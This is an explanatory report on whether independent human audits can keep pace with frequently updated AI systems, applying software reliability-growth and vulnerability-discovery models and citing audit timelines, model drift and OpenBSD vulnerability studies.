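# Estimating whether human audits can keep pace with rapidly changing AI systems

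## What would it mean for human audits to keep pace with an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is an examination, by people outside the team that built it, that produces findings others can rely on. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators want such findings because many of the facts that bear on a system's safety are confidential or mean little to non-specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition for the most capable systems, in which outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Audits take time, and the developer keeps changing the system while they are under way. Each change can add new ways for the system to go wrong. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that several specialists doubt auditors can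 keep up.

METR's work on one model family shows how hard it is for audits to keep pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined successive versions of Claude Mythos, a large language model that Anthropic offers to vetted organisations. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and published a summary on September 1, the day Anthropic released the model. On September 22, METR (2026) published a summary for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, after the same length of access. By September 23, METR had also written down its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) published them on November 9, the day Anthropic released the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

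The September 1 findings therefore covered the newest released version of Mythos for ten weeks. The observations on its successor were of a snapshot, not the finished product, and were 47 days old when published. METR was estimating how much these models could speed up AI research, not listing their failures, so this case is evidence only about timing. Other audits run longer. Under the agreement described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce has six weeks of access to a handful of OpenAI's models starting in early December 2026, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

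### Failures and discovery curves

A failure is a distinct way that a system can behave unacceptably, whether by accident or because someone makes it do so. In tests of Mythos 5, for example, METR (2026) saw the model occasionally misinterpret nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. A vulnerability is a failure that an attacker can exploit, such as a phrasing that gets a request past a safety filter. Because failures must be distinct, a hundred differently worded prompts that all exploit the same gap in a filter count as one failure.

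Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as unacceptable. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when the system notices a gap in its own reasoning and hands the case to a human. An auditor who graded only the final answers would count a different number of failures in the same transcripts.

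A discovery curve plots the cumulative number of distinct failures found against time or search effort. Its slope is the discovery rate, the number of new distinct failures found per unit of time or effort. Saturation is the flattening of this curve, whatever its cause. One possible cause is depletion, a fall in the number of undiscovered failures. But a curve plotted against time will also flatten if testers search less.

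### How a deployed system changes

The most visible change is the release of a new model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Developers save snapshots of a model during the training that leads to each release, and further training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Safeguards can change even when the model does not. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the numbers that training sets. Fable, the version for general use, adds classifiers that detect requests in risky fields and pass them to an older model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models has an entry from June 11, two days after release, that records a change in how one of these safeguards behaved. An auditor who had tested that safeguard on launch day would have had to retest it that week. According to Anthropic's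 *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, the company kept Fable's biological safeguards and adjusted those for cybersecurity, so only some of the earlier evidence about safeguards still applied.

Developers also change the instructions and tools around a model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with the problem by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on the claude.ai website. Tools and data sources introduce other failures. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents it as current and the technician follows it, although no single component has obviously broken.

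Drift is change in a deployed system's behaviour that no announced release accounts for. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model's name can mislead the people who rely on it. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for instance through new filters or default settings. In "product drift", the name comes to refer to a different model, or to none. Facchini had four models make investment decisions about startups in September 2025 and repeated the exercise a year later. Only one was still available under its old name, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

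Brundage and colleagues add shifts in user behaviour to the list. New users with new purposes may run into existing failures, so a jump in reported failures does not necessarily mean that the developer has introduced new ones.

### The rates behind the question

"Keeping pace" combines several rates that different people control. The introduction rate is the number of new failures that changes to the system add per unit of time, and it depends on the developer. The discovery rate depends on how hard and how well auditors search, and on how much there is to find. Once auditors find an apparent failure, somebody must confirm that it is real and new, and the developer must then fix it. Audit throughput is the amount of searching, checking and reporting that an audit team completes per unit of time. It mostly excludes repair, since few auditors can alter the system they examine.

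The undiscovered pool connects the first two rates. It consists of the failures present in the system at a given moment that no auditor has found, and over any period it obeys a simple account:

pool at the end = pool at the start + failures introduced − failures found − failures that changes removed before anyone found them

The last term, which is easy to forget, is for undiscovered failures that disappear when a developer withdraws a tool. A second account covers the findings awaiting repair, which increase with each discovery and decrease with each fix.

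### Four tests of keeping pace

Audits pass the growth test if the undiscovered pool does not grow over the period, which requires discoveries and accidental removals together to at least match introductions. Passing does not show how large the pool was at the start.

The pool passes the size test if it stays below a tolerable number of failures. Someone has to choose that number, and a single limit for all failures would be a poor choice because some are much worse than others. A company might tolerate a hundred undiscovered formatting errors but not one undiscovered way to extract its customers' passwords. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are benign while some are catastrophic, and they approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity.

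Under the repair test, people must check and repair findings as fast as they arrive. Audits can fail this test because they have become more productive. If a team doubles its discoveries while the developer's engineers work at the same speed as before, the queue of unrepaired findings gets longer.

An audit passes the currency test if its evidence still describes the system when somebody makes a decision based on it. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", and the date can matter quickly. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 published evaluations and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested model families already had a successor. Iacono picked the 40 for variety rather than at random, so the figures do not describe the whole field.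 An older result remains true of the system that the researchers tested, but it is unclear how much of it carries over to the system now in use.

The tests can give different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system starts with 300 undiscovered failures, and its owner will tolerate no more than 100. Each week, changes to the system add six failures, auditors find eight, and the developer checks and repairs five of those eight.

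| Illustration (invented numbers) | Start | After 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered pool | 300 | 280 |
| Found but not yet repaired | 0 | 30 |
| All failures in the system | 300 | 310 |

These audits pass the growth test, because the pool has fallen by 20, but they fail the size test by a wide margin. They also fail the repair test, because the queue grows by three a week, and the system now contains more failures in total than it did when the auditors began. If the developer swaps the model in week 11 and a customer relies on the week-10 report in week 12, the audits also fail the currency test until someone establishes which findings still hold. Conversely, a system that starts with ten undiscovered failures, gains one a week and has no auditors fails the growth test from the first week but stays under the limit of 100 for 89 weeks.

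### Why people turn to software reliability, and what data it needs

In practice, nobody can observe the size of the pool, which was given in the example. Finding eight new failures a week is consistent with a pool of 300 if the auditors have a 2.7% chance of finding any given failure in a week, and equally consistent with a pool of 1,600 if the chance is 0.5%. This chance, per unit of time, is the per-failure detection rate, *b*. Without some way to separate *b* from the size of the pool, the auditors can't determine the result of either the growth test or the size test.

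Software engineers have long had a version of this problem. Testers find bugs, programmers fix them, and a manager has to judge how many remain before shipping the product. A reliability-growth model is a statistical model that forecasts future failures from the record of failures found and fixed. A vulnerability discovery model is the same or a related kind of model, fitted to security vulnerabilities. These models are attractive for AI auditing because they try to estimate unobserved problems from observed ones. Pan and colleagues apply the idea to AI by treating retraining, a revised policy or a tighter permission as equivalent to a bug fix.

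Traditional reliability models do not fit AI systems exactly. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) points to their assumption that reliability approaches certainty as testing goes on indefinitely. This may not hold for AI, because its performance depends more heavily on its surroundings. Bastani and Chen proposed one remedy in 1990, which combines a stream of failures that decreases over time with another that continues at a fixed rate.

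Reliability also differs from safety. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment, the standard definition from the American National Standards Institute. This definition doesn't account for how severe failures are, so a system that often fails harmlessly can be less reliable but safer than one whose rare failures are catastrophic. An audit that counts remaining failures should therefore also record their severity.

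Any such estimate needs the date someone found each failure, which may be months before publication. The repair test also needs the dates of checking and repair. Auditors should log rediscoveries, cases in which someone independently finds a failure that another person has already found, because the overlap between searchers helps estimate how many failures remain unfound.

The estimate also needs a measure of effort, because raw counts can mislead. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, occasions on which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars disengaged only 0.083 times per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox's. Pan and colleagues note that a count of events is not a rate without a measure of exposure. For cars, that measure is miles driven. For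 an audit, it could be hours worked, prompts sent or money spent on computing. Epoch AI raised this point about the many software vulnerabilities that companies found with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic's programme for that work involved up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the spike in discoveries may partly reflect heavier spending on the search.

Finally, the estimate needs a change log that links each finding to the exact version of the system tested, including the safeguards, prompts and tools around the model. Published research seldom identifies even the model precisely; only seven of Iacono's 40 evaluations did. Outside auditors cannot fill this gap alone when a provider changes a model without announcing it, so Facchini wants every response to include a record of the model version that produced it.

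Records that combine all of this are scarce. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) introduced a public repository to ease the shortage, and the self-driving data come from it. Pan and colleagues found no failure records in the repository for agents built on language models.

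## How do reliability-growth models forecast failures not yet found?

Reliability-growth models estimate how many failures remain undiscovered from how quickly discoveries slow down. For example, the two pools of 300 and 1,600 failures could each yield eight discoveries a week at first. If nobody adds failures and the auditors keep searching in the same way, the smaller pool will yield about four a week after half a year, and the larger about seven. With a long enough record, auditors can therefore tell which pool they are searching.

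Software engineers call a hidden defect a fault or a bug, and usually use "failure" for the moment it becomes visible. The models count each defect once, so each one corresponds to one distinct failure in an audit.

Most of the classic models describe discovery in the same way, which Miller (1985) set out in general form in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*. Each failure has its own detection rate, b, and testers remove it the first time they see it. The chance that a failure is still undiscovered after a search of length t is e^(−bt), so the expected number found by time t is the sum of 1 − e^(−bt) over all the failures in the system. The models make different assumptions about how detection rates are distributed across failures.

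### Equal failures: Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto

Jelinski and Moranda published the simplest model in 1972. It assumes that the software starts with N failures, all equally easy to find. The discovery rate after i fixes is (N − i)b, so each fix lowers it by b. With 100 failures and b = 0.05 a week, testers find five a week at first and 2.5 a week after 50 fixes. They wait 20 weeks on average for the last one.

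In 1979 Goel and Okumoto described the same process with a smooth curve:

m(t) = N(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected cumulative number of failures found by time t, N is the expected total, and b is the detection rate, which is the same for every failure. In the lecture slides *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Malaiya derives this curve from the single assumption that bugs are found and removed at a rate proportional to the number present. The number remaining, N e^(−bt), and the discovery rate, Nb e^(−bt), therefore both shrink exponentially. If b is 0.05 a week, both halve about every 14 weeks.

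The two models differ only in whether the starting number of failures is fixed or random with an average of N. Miller showed that a single debugging record cannot show which model is correct, because once the number of discoveries is known, both imply the same distribution of discovery dates. An audit produces only one such record, so the choice of model matters little for it.

### Unequal failures: Musa-Okumoto and the power law

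Musa and Okumoto proposed a curve in 1984 that flattens more slowly:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

λ₀ is the initial discovery rate, and θ controls how fast discoveries slow down. The discovery rate at time t is λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt), which also equals λ₀e^(−θm), where m is the expected number of failures found by then. Each discovery therefore cuts the rate by a fixed proportion, about 1.3% when θ = 0.0135. So early discoveries lower the rate most, as expected if testers find the easiest failures first. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, notes that the model is closely related to an earlier one by Moranda, in which the failure rate drops by the same proportion at every step.

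The power law of Duane and Crow is older. It is also known as Crow-AMSAA, after the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, where Crow worked:

m(t) = at^β

The constant a is the expected number of failures found in the first unit of time, and β determines how the discovery rate changes. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if β is below 1, it falls over time. With β = 0.5, testers must search four times as long to double the number of failures they have found. The model's fit is easy to check by eye because the curve is a straight line with slope β on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. The model describes the first few days badly because, for any β below 1, the formula gives an infinite discovery rate at time zero.

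The logarithm and the power law never level off, so these models have no total N to estimate. Miller showed that all four models are special or limiting cases of one family, in which detection rates follow variants of a gamma distribution. At one extreme, all failures are equally easy to find, which gives Jelinski-Moranda and Goel-Okumoto. As the rates spread out, with more failures that are very hard to find, the family gives Musa-Okumoto and then the power law. An analyst who picks a model is therefore making an assumption about how much failures differ in how hard they are to find, usually before seeing any of the hard ones.

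### Two models that agree for 20 weeks

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that choice. A Goel-Okumoto model with N = 100 and b = 0.05 a week starts at five discoveries a week, as does a Musa-Okumoto model with λ₀ = 5 a week and θ = 0.0135.

| Illustration (invented numbers): expected failures found by | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Week 5 | 22 | 22 |
| Week 10 | 39 | 38 |
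| Week 20 | 63 | 63 |
| Week 40 | 86 | 97 |
| Week 100 | 99 | 152 |

During the first 20 weeks, the curves stay within about one failure of each other. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 40 by about six in either direction, so an audit team with 20 weeks of data could not tell which model was right. By week 100, however, the models' forecasts differ widely. Under Goel-Okumoto, fewer than one failure remains on average, and the discovery rate has fallen to one every 30 weeks. Under Musa-Okumoto, auditors still find one every 11 days, and the number left to find is unlimited.

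Most of the failures in an unlimited pool are ones that almost nobody will ever see. With these parameters, about 170 failures have a weekly chance of discovery between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and together they yield roughly one discovery every 15 weeks. Another 170 are ten times harder to find, and the pattern continues indefinitely. No real system has infinitely many failures, but a very large number of obscure ones would produce much the same curve over two years of searching.

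The team would need to double its record from 20 weeks to 40 before the evidence began to favour one model. Over those extra 20 weeks, one model forecasts 23 further discoveries and the other forecasts 34, a gap of about twice the usual chance variation.

Miller (1988), in *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability*, made the same point by simulating failures at a constant average rate of one every two units of time. He compared the failures in the first 100 units with a straight line and a Musa-Okumoto curve. The noise in the data was at least as large as the gap between the two, and he judged that both would probably pass a statistical test as the true model. But for the next 100 units, the line gives 50 failures and the curve about 27. The line was correct, so an analyst who preferred the curve would have wrongly concluded that failures were becoming less frequent.

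### How analysts fit the parameters

Fitting a model means choosing the parameter values that best match the record of discoveries. The least-squares method chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the model's curve and the observed counts. Malaiya teaches students to do this in a spreadsheet, and warns that the program can settle on values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. Repeating the fit from several starting guesses guards against this. A close fit to cumulative counts is weaker evidence than it appears, because each count includes all the earlier ones, so one lucky week of discoveries raises every later count.

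Maximum likelihood instead selects the parameters that would have made the observed dates most probable. For Goel-Okumoto, with n failures found in a period of length T, it gives

N = n / (1 − e^(−bT))

The denominator is the estimated share of failures that testers have already found. A second equation, which has to be solved numerically, determines b. An example in *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering* uses 30 failure times to estimate N = 57 and b = 0.0008, which leaves an estimated 27 failures still to find.

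This estimate of N can be very unstable. For a given number of discoveries and length of search, it depends only on the average date of discovery. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that auditors find 63 failures in 20 weeks. If the average discovery comes 8.4 weeks into the search, the estimated total is about 100. If it comes at 9 weeks, the estimate is 139, and at 9.5 weeks it is 243. At 10 weeks, the midpoint, the record shows no slowdown and the method gives no finite answer. Moving the average from 8.4 to 9.5 weeks, a delay of about eight days, more than doubles the estimate, so a single figure for N is of little use without a range around it.

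### How analysts test the forecasts

A model that fits past discoveries well may still forecast badly. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) pointed out that different models can make very different predictions about the same software. They proposed ways for users to find the model most appropriate to their own data, rather than looking for the best model in general.

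The usual method is to forecast one step ahead. For example, an analyst fits the model to the first 30 discoveries and forecasts the wait until the 31st. When the 31st arrives, the analyst compares the forecast with the actual wait, adds the new date to the record, refits the model and forecasts the wait until the 32nd. Repeating this produces a long series of forecasts, each based only on earlier discoveries.

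Each forecast is a probability distribution for the time until the next failure. After that failure occurs, the analyst records u, the probability the forecast gave to a wait no longer than the actual one. If the forecasts are sound, the values of u will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low values mean that failures keep arriving sooner than forecast, so the model is too optimistic. A graph of these values, called a u-plot, reveals such systematic errors. Brocklehurst et al. used it to recalibrate a model and make its later forecasts more accurate. Littlewood found in *Forecasting Software Reliability* (1989) that recalibration helps only in certain circumstances.

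A u-plot can look good by accident if a model is too optimistic early on and too pessimistic later. So when *Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) applied seven reliability-growth models to security vulnerabilities, it also checked for trends in the errors, using a y-plot, and for excessive noise in the forecasts. It ranked the models that passed by prequential likelihood, the product of the probability densities that a model assigned to the waits that actually occurred. A higher product means the model forecast that particular record better.

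These tests all check predictions of the next discovery, which is much easier to predict than the size of the pool. At week 20 of the illustration, Goel-Okumoto gives an average wait of 3.8 days until the next failure, and Musa-Okumoto gives 3.3. Both models could pass every one-step test and still give conflicting forecasts of whether the pool will be nearly empty by week 100. Before relying on a long-range forecast, a team should fit the model to the first half of an old record and check how well it predicts the second half.

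Miller considered the models suitable for software of moderate reliability, where testers see a fair number of failures, and accepted that approximate answers can be useful there. *Quantification of software reliability* (Vallée, 2025) describes the results in industry as mixed: organizations such as AT&T, IBM and NASA adopted the techniques, but they never became as widespread as Vallée thinks they should have.

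### Why discoveries often slow down so gradually

In an exponential decline, the discovery rate halves at equal intervals. Large software systems often improve much more slowly. Adams reviewed the history of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s and found that the failure rate after testing for time t was roughly proportional to 1/t, so testers must double their total effort each time they want to halve the rate. Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that a large, complex system therefore needs at least 100,000 hours of testing if it is to run for 100,000 hours between failures.

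Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a system starts with N₀ failures and that testers remove each one when they find it. Let E(t) be the expected number of failures that the next test reveals after t tests. Since testers find the easier failures first, E falls over time. The number found so far is the sum of E over all the tests to date, and every term in that sum is at least as large as the current one. The total found is therefore at least t × E(t), and it cannot exceed N₀, which gives

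E(t) ≤ k/t

for some constant k below N₀. Put simply, if discoveries are slowing down, the current rate cannot be higher than the average rate so far.

This shows that the rate falls at least as fast as 1/t, but not why it falls so slowly. Brady and colleagues argue that in a large system the rate stays close to this limit over a wide range of t. Their argument works if failures are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of difficulty, so that about as many take between 1,000 and 10,000 tests to find as take between 10,000 and 100,000. After t tests, failures with a chance per test much higher than 1/t are mostly gone, and those with a much lower chance rarely appear. Most discoveries therefore come from failures with a chance of around 1/t. The number of these stays about the same as t grows, and each contributes about 1/t to the rate, so the rate falls roughly as 1/t.

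The limit is better supported than the claim that real systems stay close to it. A system with 100 equally easy failures also obeys the limit, but its discovery rate falls exponentially, which is eventually faster than 1/t. How well 1/t describes a real system therefore depends on how widely its failures vary in difficulty, and that has to be determined from data. In Adams's data, the difficulty of the hard-to-find failures was spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale, though this did not hold for the easiest ones. The Musa-Okumoto model assumes this kind of spread, and its discovery rate approaches 1/(θt) in the long run.

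Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, suggest why difficulty varies so much. A program has to take a particular series of branches to reach a given piece of code, so the chance of reaching it is the product of the chances at each branch. Products of many varying factors tend towards a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Bishop and Bloomfield tested the idea on an antenna program of more than 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency. The distribution of how often its blocks of code ran was close to log-normal, and the blocks where 28 known faults were located did not differ significantly from the rest.

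They also cite Mullen's analyses of several IBM and Stratus operating systems, in which σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the failure rates, ranged from about 2.6 to 3.5. With σ = 3, the failure rates of the middle two-thirds of the faults span a factor of about 400. The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that all faults have the same failure rate. When the rates differ, it tends to underestimate how many faults are left, because new failures become rare once the easily triggered faults have been found, even if many others remain.

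### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restate a limit they first published in 1996, which holds however the detection rates are spread. Consider one failure with detection rate x. After a search of length t it is still undiscovered with probability e^(−xt), so its expected contribution to the discovery rate is

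x e^(−xt)

An easy failure contributes little because testers have probably removed it, and a very hard one contributes little because it seldom appears. The largest contribution lies in between. The derivative with respect to x is (1 − xt)e^(−xt), which is zero when x = 1/t. Substituting this value gives a maximum of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. With N failures, the expected discovery rate after time t is therefore at most

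N/(et)

If a system starts with 100 failures, this limit is 1.84 discoveries a week after 20 weeks and 0.37 after 100. The Goel-Okumoto illustration reaches the limit at week 20, because its detection rate of 0.05 happens to equal 1/20, and is far below it by week 100. The Musa-Okumoto illustration is above the limit at week 100, with 0.65 discoveries a week, which is possible only because its pool is not restricted to 100 failures.

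The bound does not use data on the failures found, so someone has to supply N in advance, for instance from the size of the program and the usual density of defects in similar code. Bishop and Bloomfield concede that it is hard to be sure such an estimate is close. If testers find more than N failures, the bound was wrong from the start. The bound also limits only the average failure rate, and the true rate can be higher. If there is only one failure and it has the worst possible detection rate, it has a 37% chance of surviving the search, in which case the true rate is 1/t, or 2.7 times the bound. With many failures, such differences largely cancel out.

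Bishop and Bloomfield show that if detection rates are log-normal, the bound tightens to N/(√(2π)σt), where σ is the standard deviation of the rates' logarithms. For σ = 3, this is a little over a third of the general bound.

### What goes wrong when the assumptions fail

The standard versions of these models all assume a fixed system, a constant method of search, perfect repair and independent discoveries.

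Changes that introduce new failures break the assumption that the system is fixed. If developers introduce failures as fast as others are discovered, the discovery curve stays straight, and a fitted model will estimate a very large number of old failures even if only a few exist at any time and new ones keep replacing them. Anderson expects something like this balance in commercial software, where new code in each cycle can offset the gains from fixing bugs. Extended models add a term for newly introduced failures. Changes can also remove failures before anyone finds them, which makes earlier forecasts too high.

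Search methods are seldom constant either. If auditors work fewer hours over time but the analyst plots discoveries against the calendar, the estimated pool is too small. If they get a better tool halfway through, discoveries surge and the estimate is likely to be too large. Ozment recommends adjusting calendar time for the number of testers, working days and holidays. Such adjustments can matter a great deal. Malaiya counts 258 vulnerabilities disclosed in Windows NT between 1995 and 2007, of which 51 appeared in December, more than twice the monthly average.

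Even with constant effort, a forecast can miss failures if the search covers only part of the system. Brady and colleagues describe a common experience in software companies, where one team tests a product until new bugs become rare, and the next tester quickly finds several important ones. The first team could not have predicted those bugs from its data, because its tests would hardly ever have triggered them. The N in a fitted model is best understood as the number of failures that this kind of search can reach.

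Imperfect repair distorts forecasts of how often a system will fail in use more than it distorts the discovery curve, because the forecasts leave out failures that users still encounter. The count of distinct failures stays correct if auditors recognise a failure that returns after an unsuccessful fix, but the pool looks too large if they mistake it for a new one. One correction that Brady and colleagues mention treats each discovery as removing only 0.85 of a bug. Bishop and Bloomfield raise their bound to Nd/(et), where d is the number of times a failure occurs before somebody corrects it. According to Anderson, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time that customers reported them. With d = 8, the bound for 100 failures after 100 weeks rises from 0.37 a week to 2.9, including repeats. A repair that creates a new failure has the same effect as any other addition to the system.

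Discoveries are not independent when one leads to another. Anderson gives the example of the cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. They had been in use for some 20 years when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and many more soon followed. A burst like this late in a record makes the pool look large, while a burst at the beginning makes the discovery rate seem to decline steeply afterward. Bursts also make the estimates seem more precise than they are. Sixty failures found in 12 groups of five may contain little more information about the trend than 12 separate discoveries.

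Analysts can reduce the problem by counting each group of related discoveries once, as Ozment did in one version of the vulnerability data. The model then forecasts the number of future groups, so analysts need a separate estimate of how many failures each group will contain.

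## Have these models predicted the discovery of security vulnerabilities?

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested reliability-growth models on public records of security vulnerabilities. Some models have forecast the time until the next discovery fairly well, but their estimates of how many vulnerabilities remain have been much less dependable. The work began with a dispute over whether searching for vulnerabilities makes software safer.

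### Rescorla finds no clear decline

When a researcher publishes a vulnerability, attackers learn about it too, and many users are slow to install the fix. Rescorla (2004) argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that publication is worth this risk only if attackers would probably have found the vulnerability anyway. If there are so many undiscovered vulnerabilities that years of searching hardly reduce their number, an attacker is very unlikely to find the same one as the researcher.

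Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a vulnerability index run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to count the vulnerabilities found per quarter in one version each of four operating systems. Windows NT 4.0 had 111 in total and Solaris 2.5.1 had 106, and neither showed a visible decline in discoveries over about seven years. Neither a straight line nor a Goel-Okumoto curve showed a significant trend in any of the four systems. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000. Discoveries declined significantly only in the 1999 group.

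Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities produced a falling discovery curve, with a half-life of about 2.5 years. But this overstates depletion, because programs released late in the period could not yet have any old vulnerabilities. Rescorla could not rule out a constant discovery rate over long periods from these data.

Finding no statistically significant decline is weaker than showing that the rate was constant. Red Hat Linux 7.0, for example, had 51 vulnerabilities in 33 months, and the best-fitting line showed quarterly discoveries falling by 0.63 each quarter. That slope would take discoveries from about eight a quarter to between one and two over the period, but it was not statistically significant. Because the test can miss a decline that steep, it is poor evidence against a gentler one. The dates were also unreliable, because people who reported vulnerabilities often checked only recent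 versions of a program, which made old vulnerabilities look new.

### Ozment's forecasts for OpenBSD

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, sought better dates for vulnerabilities by studying OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers emphasise security and publish every change to its source code. These records let Ozment trace each vulnerability back to the day somebody wrote the faulty code.

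In the first 30 months after the release of OpenBSD 2.2 in December 1997, people found 39 vulnerabilities that had been in it from the start. Ozment tried fitting 17 models to these data, and two fitted acceptably. One estimated a total of 43 vulnerabilities, with an upper 95% limit of 57, and the other estimated about 50. On these estimates, only four to eleven remained undiscovered.

A longer record soon contradicted both estimates. Ozment extended the record to 54 months and counted 68 vulnerabilities, even after merging related ones. Ozment also searched two more databases the second time, which may explain part of the excess. But 15 of the 68 date from 2001 and 2002, more than either model predicted would ever appear after May 2000. Ozment later added a note to the first paper saying that depletion had started later and proceeded more slowly than the paper had predicted.

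Ozment tested seven models on the 54-month record. None passed on the full list of 79 vulnerabilities, but three passed when related vulnerabilities were counted as a single discovery. Musa-Okumoto gave the best forecasts, with a mean time to the next discovery of 42.5 days and 58.4% of vulnerabilities already found. The percentage is hard to interpret because Musa-Okumoto has no finite total number of vulnerabilities. Ozment calls it a "purification level", an index that would equal 100% for a program with no vulnerabilities left. The geometric model, which also passed, gave 33.1 days and 50.5%.

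Ozment also ran a Laplace test, which checks whether events cluster towards the beginning or end of a record. The test could not rule out a constant discovery rate, so Ozment judged the results inconclusive. Interest in computer security had surged during those years, and the growing number of people looking for vulnerabilities could have hidden a real decline.

In the 30-month paper, Ozment also tested Rescorla's claim that rediscovery is rare by checking the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and contacting some of the people named. Of 182 vulnerabilities with a credited finder, at least 14, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders before Microsoft released a patch, which usually took less than three months. Rescorla's pooled Goel-Okumoto curve implies about a 6% chance that someone will find a given vulnerability in any three months. The two figures come from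 different software, so their similarity may be partly luck, but the rate of rediscovery in Microsoft's software was clearly not negligible.

### Separating old code from new

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, followed OpenBSD from version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005. At least 61% of the code in the last version they studied had not changed since version 2.3. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62% were already present in version 2.3.

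Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. By the end of the sixth year, the Laplace test showed a statistically significant decline. Musa-Okumoto was again the best of seven models, and only it passed the tests of fit and forecasting. In the fitted curve, the discovery rate slowed from one vulnerability every 20 days to one every 42. The decline was gradual, and half of the foundational vulnerabilities in the record took more than 2.6 years to be found.

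The total for the whole operating system fell much less, as the study's counts for each version show:

| Vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD | First 3.5 years | Last 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Already present in version 2.3 | 55 | 29 |
| Introduced later | 18 | 31 |
| All | 73 | 60 |

The table omits the six months in between, which had seven reports. Discoveries of old vulnerabilities fell by nearly half, but discoveries of newer ones offset half of that drop. An analyst with only the totals would have seen a slight decline and could not have known that discoveries of old vulnerabilities had fallen much more.

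Ozment's model forecast an average wait of 42.5 days between discoveries as of the end of May 2002, which the same record can roughly check. Between February 2002 and November 2005, the average wait between discoveries of foundational vulnerabilities was 49 days. The forecast was about right, given that the two studies start from slightly different versions and the model predicts longer waits over time.

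In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and examined 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of the Firefox browser. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code in each release fell over time in both programs, with occasional exceptions. In newly written code, it rose and fell without a clear trend, so they concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. If they are right, the improvement came mostly from repairs to old code.

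Some of the apparent improvement is due to timing. The record ends in 2020, so for a 2019 release it includes only vulnerabilities found within about a year. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this for the last few releases, but the undercount probably goes back further. A tenth of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities went more than 7.3 years without a patch, and AI systems have found old flaws since the record ended. Because the study measured density and did not fit a discovery model, it supports the finding that old code improves but does not test any forecast.

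### The logistic model

The classic models assume steady searching, but the attention a product receives usually changes over its life. Few people examine a new operating system at first. Many more do once it becomes popular, and they lose interest when a successor replaces it. Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, describe this pattern with a logistic model:

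dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

Here the left side is the discovery rate, Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A sets the speed. Ω grows with each discovery and represents rising attention, while B − Ω, the number left to find, shrinks. The discovery rate therefore starts low, rises and then falls, so the cumulative curve is S-shaped.

The rate peaks at AB²/4, when half of the eventual total, B, has been found. Because the curve is symmetrical, the model in effect estimates B as twice the number found at the peak, and B is hard to estimate from earlier data. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute saturation to both a smaller pool and reduced attention, so B excludes vulnerabilities in the pool that nobody looks for.

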